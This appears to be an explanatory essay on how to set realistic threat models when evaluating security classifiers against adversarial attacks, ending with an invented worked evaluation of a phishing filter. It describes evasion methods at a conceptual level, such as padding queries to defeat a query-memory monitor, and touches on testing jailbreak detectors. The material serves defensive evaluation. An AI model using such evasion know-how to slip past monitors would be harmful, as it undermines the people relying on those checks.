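Many papers on adversarial examples cite security as their motive. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined more than fifty papers that proposed defences. Nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only within a small norm limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none. They therefore asked anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of an attacker who would face those rules.

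The altered stop sign, a common justification for research on small image changes, does poorly on this test. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and doesn't depend on lighting.

### Matching the rules to a scenario

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and colleagues define what the attacker can do by the changes it is allowed to make, and they also include the order in which attacker and defender act.

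The attacker's goal may be to cause any error or one particular error. Any error that lets a phishing page through is enough for a phisher. If attackers can reach their goal without causing an error, as phishers do when they hide a page from the scanner, testing only the classifier misses that threat.

The attacker's knowledge may be anything from white-box access to a few black-box queries.

For the allowed changes, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases.

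| Allowed input | What the attacker must achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Nobody can tell the input from a given original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | The input keeps the content of a given original | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | The input looks genuine to a person | A disguise worn past guards and a face-recognition camera |
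| Content-constrained input | The input carries a required payload | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing beyond the error itself | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Only the first two cases require the attacker to work from a given original. A spammer who must deliver one particular message has a harder task than one who can send any advertisement that gets through.

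A defender who moves after the attacker can train on samples of the attack, but one who moves first must prepare for every attack the threat model allows. In spam filtering, the attacker and defender take turns.

*WAPP* (2026), a study of a web firewall that learns its rules from live traffic, also specifies how many sources an attack comes from and how it is spread over time. Its attackers corrupt the training data rather than evade a finished model, but both details also belong in an evasion test of a monitored system, because ten queries from ten accounts over a week are much harder to notice than ten from one account within a minute.

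Researchers who use the standard laboratory test settle most of these questions by convention. For example, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack uses up to 7,566 queries. They count each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. The table compares the usual laboratory choices with realistic ones.

| | Laboratory choice | Realistic choice |
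|---|---|---|
| Target | One model on its own | The complete system, or one model with a list of the layers left out |
| Access | Parameters and gradients | Whatever an outsider can get, from published weights to a single account |
| Feedback | Scores and gradients at every step | Often only a verdict, which may come late or not at all |
| Budget | Thousands of queries, or no limit | Several limits based on accounts, time and money |
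| Allowed changes | Any change within a norm limit | Any change that leaves a working object |
| Cost | None, or the number of queries | Flagged queries, accounts, labour and money |
| Success | The model gives the wrong label | The object gets past the system at its normal alarm threshold and still does its harm |

Some of the realistic choices favour the attacker, such as published weights and the freedom to make large changes.

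### The dispute over worst-case testing

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers judge attacks much more leniently than defences. A defence must withstand every attack a reviewer can imagine, while an attack only has to work under assumptions its designers chose. They counted 21 papers on attacks and four on defences among the evasion papers accepted at two leading security conferences in 2023. This count leaves out rejected papers, so it is weak evidence of unfair reviewing.

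Their detailed example is more convincing. One of the 2023 attacks targets a hospital's model for spotting improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse with white-box access to the model, who requests extra records to make one forbidden request look normal. Eykholt and colleagues point out that hospital staff would normally have no access to the model, since the IT department runs it. In a harder version, the attacker knows only 30% of a week's access log, but that is still about 24,700 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140.

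They also argue that such assumptions discourage useful defences. Monitoring, rate limits and account bans can stop an attack before it finishes, but a test that gives the attacker unrestricted access to the model doesn't measure this benefit. All 31 evasion defences in a popular IBM toolkit either filter the model's inputs or try to make the model more robust.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) assumes the opposite, that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that only the key should need to stay secret. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it with queries. Gmail's scrambling key only partly meets the first condition, because Google can choose a new key but must then retrain the model.

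Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ask for somewhat less. In their view, a convincing threat model gives the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and query access. They also don't count delay as robustness, so they consider two models equally robust even if an attack takes ten seconds against one and one second against the other. That is reasonable when the slower attack only takes more computing time, but if it also needs ten times as many accounts, the operator has gained some protection.

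Weak attacks have often misled researchers about how robust a defence is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that proved less robust than first reported. More recently, in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) attacked a detector that uses simulated quantum computing to find cyberattacks on power grids. Its F1 score, averaged over attacks and normal events, was 0.56, slightly better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. An attack prepared on another model lowered the score only to 0.52, so the detector looked robust, but an attack using the detector's own gradients lowered it to 0.01.

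Eykholt and colleagues' experiments also show why testers should assume that attackers adapt. They gave Blacklight, the defence that compares each query with earlier ones, a memory of 50 queries, and it stopped 87 of 100 attacks of one type. When the attacker inserted enough harmless queries between the hostile ones, nearly every attack succeeded. The defence still made attacks harder, because the attacker had to send the extra queries and guess the size of the memory.

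Much of the disagreement disappears once each test is matched to the question it can answer.

| Test | Question it answers | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, unchanged | Does the system stop what attackers already use? | Attackers who adapt |
| An attacker with realistic access and budget | How often does this attacker succeed, and at what cost? | Attackers with more access, skill or money |
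| White-box attack within a fixed set of changes | Can any permitted change evade the model? | Changes outside the set, and better attacks within it |

*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal activity, deliberately tests them with published prompts and attackers who do not adapt. This is a sensible way to find gaps in coverage of known attacks, but it can't show that a defence will last.

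If white-box and black-box attackers can make the same changes to an input, a model that withstands the best white-box attack also withstands black-box ones, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. This no longer follows if the black-box attacker can make other changes. Gilmer and colleagues showed this on a hardened classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its $l_\infty$ limit, despite many attempts. They drew a line across each image at a random angle, which left the digit readable. Without any knowledge of the model, they needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

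Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits match real threats poorly. They still defend using these limits, arguing that a model that fails within a small one will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. This argument is plausible for images but less so for software. For example, Li, Akil and Bertino's malware detector failed against every PGD attack on its images but against only 13% of altered program files.

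An operator can learn more by running both a white-box attack and a realistic one, with the same changes permitted in each. The difference in success rates shows how much the system's security depends on the attacker not knowing how it works.

### Stated limits and missing budgets

Two studies test security classifiers by changing input features directly, and both report the limits of this method. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked detectors of phishing addresses and network intrusions, and acknowledge that some altered records may not correspond to any possible traffic. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treated every feature of an intrusion detector as editable. They describe the result as a weakness in the model and don't claim that an attacker could send the traffic.

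With those limits stated, the results are useful for comparing models or attacks under the same rules, but not for estimating how often an intruder would succeed. The measured success rate may be very different from an intruder's. On simulated power grids, Islam and Shihavuddin found that a routine check for bad measurements flagged every record altered without regard to the physics, even when the alteration was random noise.

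Rajhans and Khawarev also show that the choice of attack can reverse a conclusion. They attacked a boosted-tree phishing detector with changes of increasing size and averaged its accuracy over all sizes. The average was 0.98 under ZOO, which estimates gradients from many small changes, and 0.36 under the Square Attack. A tree model's score moves in steps, so most small changes leave it exactly the same and ZOO's gradient estimates are usually zero.

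By the paper's formula, ZOO used 980 queries for each page at each size of change, while the Square Attack used 150. Unequal budgets often make a comparison unreliable, but this imbalance strengthens the finding because ZOO, the less effective attack, had more queries. Giving ZOO up to ten times as many steps did not help.

Nassiri and colleagues compared their attack with random noise of the same maximum size, and the attack did better in most settings.

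A result can be almost meaningless without a stated query budget. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) shows this in a neighbouring field. It studies a defence that alters a language model's answers to stop a competitor from training a good copy on them. The original evaluation let the attacker ask each of 5,231 questions once. Libon and colleagues kept the same questions but allowed at least twice as many queries, and the copy recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the defence's three weakest settings. They conclude that without a stated query budget, the measured protection is a property of the threat model and not of the defence.

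The same argument applies to a malware scanner or a spam filter. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes an attacker who has unrestricted queries "in principle" but tries to use as few as possible. A reader cannot tell from this whether an attack with ten queries or ten thousand would be realistic.

Libon and colleagues recommend basing the query budget on what the attacker could afford, compared with the attacker's next-best option, and reporting results for several budgets. Scionis and colleagues similarly argue for testing several sizes of change to the input, because robustness curves for two models can cross, so a ranking at one size may not hold at another. When they varied the size on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places in the ranking. Curves of attack success against number of queries can cross in the same way.

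### Data splits and alarm thresholds

A poor split of the data can also distort an evaluation before anyone attacks the model. The power-grid data that Islam and Shihavuddin used come in 15 files full of near-identical records. When they divided the records at random, near-copies of the test records ended up in the training data, and their best detector scored 0.905. The same type of model scored 0.594 when they kept whole files apart.

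Security datasets contain many duplicate records. Nassiri and colleagues found that about 41% of the records in a popular intrusion dataset were exact duplicates, and removed them. Phishing pages built from one kit pose a similar problem, so the evaluator should put all of them on the same side of the train-test split. In another dataset, Nassiri and colleagues removed seven features that could each, on their own, separate attacks from normal traffic with over 97% accuracy. A detector that relies on such a feature may do badly on a real network.

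The split should also be by date. A model trained on pages from January to June and tested on pages from August faces new brands, kits and tricks, as it would in use. With a random split, it may already have learned from August's campaigns. Herzog and colleagues split their Android apps by date, while Pierazzi and colleagues split theirs at random. Likewise, any harmless code that the attacker copies must have existed on the day of the simulated attack.

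Researchers often balance their data so that half the inputs are harmful. Rajhans and Khawarev drew equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs from a dataset in which attacks made up 6.8% of the traffic. Allagan and colleagues used an alarm threshold of 0.5 on a collection in which 44% of the sites were phishing sites. Both choices are acceptable for comparing models, but an operator would probably need a different threshold.

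Suppose a mail provider's filter gives harmless pages an average score of 0 and phishing pages an average of 4. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An attack lowers every phishing page's score by 1.5. If the filter blocks pages that score above $t$, the attack success rate among pages it originally blocked is

$$\frac{\Phi(4-t)-\Phi(2.5-t)}{\Phi(4-t)},$$

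where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the result for three thresholds.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Phishing blocked, no attack | Phishing blocked under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 99% | 80% | 19% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 95% | 57% | 40% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 82% | 28% | 66% |

Every row uses the same model and attack, but a researcher who accepts 5% false alarms would report that the attack usually fails, while one who accepts 0.1% would report that it usually works.

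The share of harmful inputs determines which row is realistic. If there are 100 phishing pages for every 100,000 harmless ones, the 1% threshold produces about 95 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, while the 0.1% threshold produces about 82 correct alarms and 100 false ones. On balanced data, even the 5% threshold would look acceptable, because about 95% of its alarms would be correct.

A low false positive rate is also hard to measure. At a rate of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 harmless pages would produce one false alarm on average, so a result of zero or three is weak evidence that the true rate is different. The harmless inputs must also resemble real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* checks whether a threshold set on curated harmless prompts still works on traffic closer to everyday use. It also adds a 1% false positive limit to the 5% limit of earlier evaluations, because false alarms take up analysts'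 time.

### A worked evaluation of a phishing filter

In this invented example, a phisher builds a fake bank page and emails links to it. The mail provider's filter opens each link and classifies the page. The phisher knows from published research what such filters examine, but has no access to the model or its scores. The phisher sends messages to test mailboxes and sees only whether each one arrives in the inbox or the junk folder.

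The testers trained the filter on pages from January to June. They used harmless pages from July to set its threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and in August the rate was 0.13%. They collected 500 phishing pages in August, grouped by kit so that none had a close copy in the training data. The filter blocked 400 of them, and the attack starts from those 400.

The attacker may make any of 20 kinds of change to a page's code, text and images. A page counts as working if its form still delivers a test password and reviewers still recognise the bank. Each search ends when a page passes the filter or the budget runs out. The provider suspends a sender account after five flagged messages, and a new account costs $0.50. The testers spent 120 hours building the attack and value their time at $40 an hour.

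| Result for 400 blocked pages | 10 queries per page | 100 queries per page | 1,000 queries per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the filter | 60 (15%) | 180 (45%) | 260 (65%) |
| Passed with changes chosen at random | 44 (11%) | 112 (28%) | 160 (40%) |
| Share of passing pages that still worked | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Passed and worked | 54 (14%) | 144 (36%) | 182 (46%) |
| Flagged queries in all searches | 3,640 | 27,520 | 177,440 |
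| Flagged queries per working page | 67 | 191 | 975 |
| Cost of accounts | $364 | $2,752 | $17,744 |
| Cost of labour | $4,800 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Delivered by the whole mail system | 18 (5%) | 45 (11%) | 52 (13%) |
| Total cost per delivered page | $287 | $168 | $434 |

A headline of "65% evasion" would be accurate but misleading. Nearly a third of those pages no longer worked, and the system's other layers, such as checks on the sender and domain age, stopped most of the rest. The whole system delivered only 13% of the pages.

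The flagged queries include those from failed searches. With a budget of ten queries per search, the 340 failed searches produced 3,400 flags. The 60 successful searches took five queries on average, and only the last query in each passed, so they added 240 flags.

For this attacker, a budget of 100 queries per page gives the lowest cost per delivered page, because the cost of building the tool is spread over more delivered pages than at ten queries. An attacker with the same tool and ten times as many pages would pay less by stopping at ten queries, about $47 per delivered page compared with $72 at 100 queries.

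Time also limits the search. If each verdict takes five minutes, 100 queries in a row take just over eight hours and 1,000 take 83 hours. Allagan and colleagues cite research in which 95% of phishing campaigns ended within 72 hours, so a phisher would have to run the 1,000-query search before the launch or send queries in parallel.

The testers should also report how the system handles unaltered inputs. Gilmer and colleagues describe a test set attack, in which the attacker sends such inputs and hopes that the model gets some wrong. The filter missed 100 of the original 500 pages, and the whole system delivered 30 of those. Those 30 pages get through with almost no effort and outnumber the 18 gained from ten queries per page, but a phisher who needs one particular page delivered cannot rely on this attack.

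Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the others about how much weight such ordinary errors deserve, arguing that it matters more how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it. A phisher could run a whole campaign using a change that works on every page, but may benefit only once from a page that slips through by chance. The report can show which of its own filter's errors are repeatable by listing the changes that succeeded on many pages.

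The testers then repeat the attack with full knowledge of the model and the same 20 kinds of change. This time 340 pages pass the filter and 238 of those still work. That is 60% of all the pages tested, compared with 36% for the attacker who saw 100 verdicts. If the model leaked, the filter could therefore let through working versions of roughly another quarter of the pages. Neither figure covers attacks that use other kinds of change.

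This run is also a check on the others. If the attacker with full knowledge had done worse than the one who saw only verdicts, the white-box attack would have been faulty. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks of this kind, such as confirming that success rises with the permitted size of the change and that random changes do worse than the attack. They also ask researchers to publish their code and settings so that others can look for a stronger attack.

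With 400 pages, the 11% delivered at 100 queries has a margin of error of about three percentage points, or more if many pages come from the same few kits. The testers sent only finished pages through the whole system, so they do not know whether its other layers would have interrupted the search. They also did not test a phisher who prepares pages on a substitute model.

The provider can use the results to compare defenses. If stricter registration raised the price of an account from $0.50 to $5, the lowest cost per delivered page would rise from $168 to $469 without any change to the classifier. A phisher who prepared the pages on a substitute model would avoid most of that increase.
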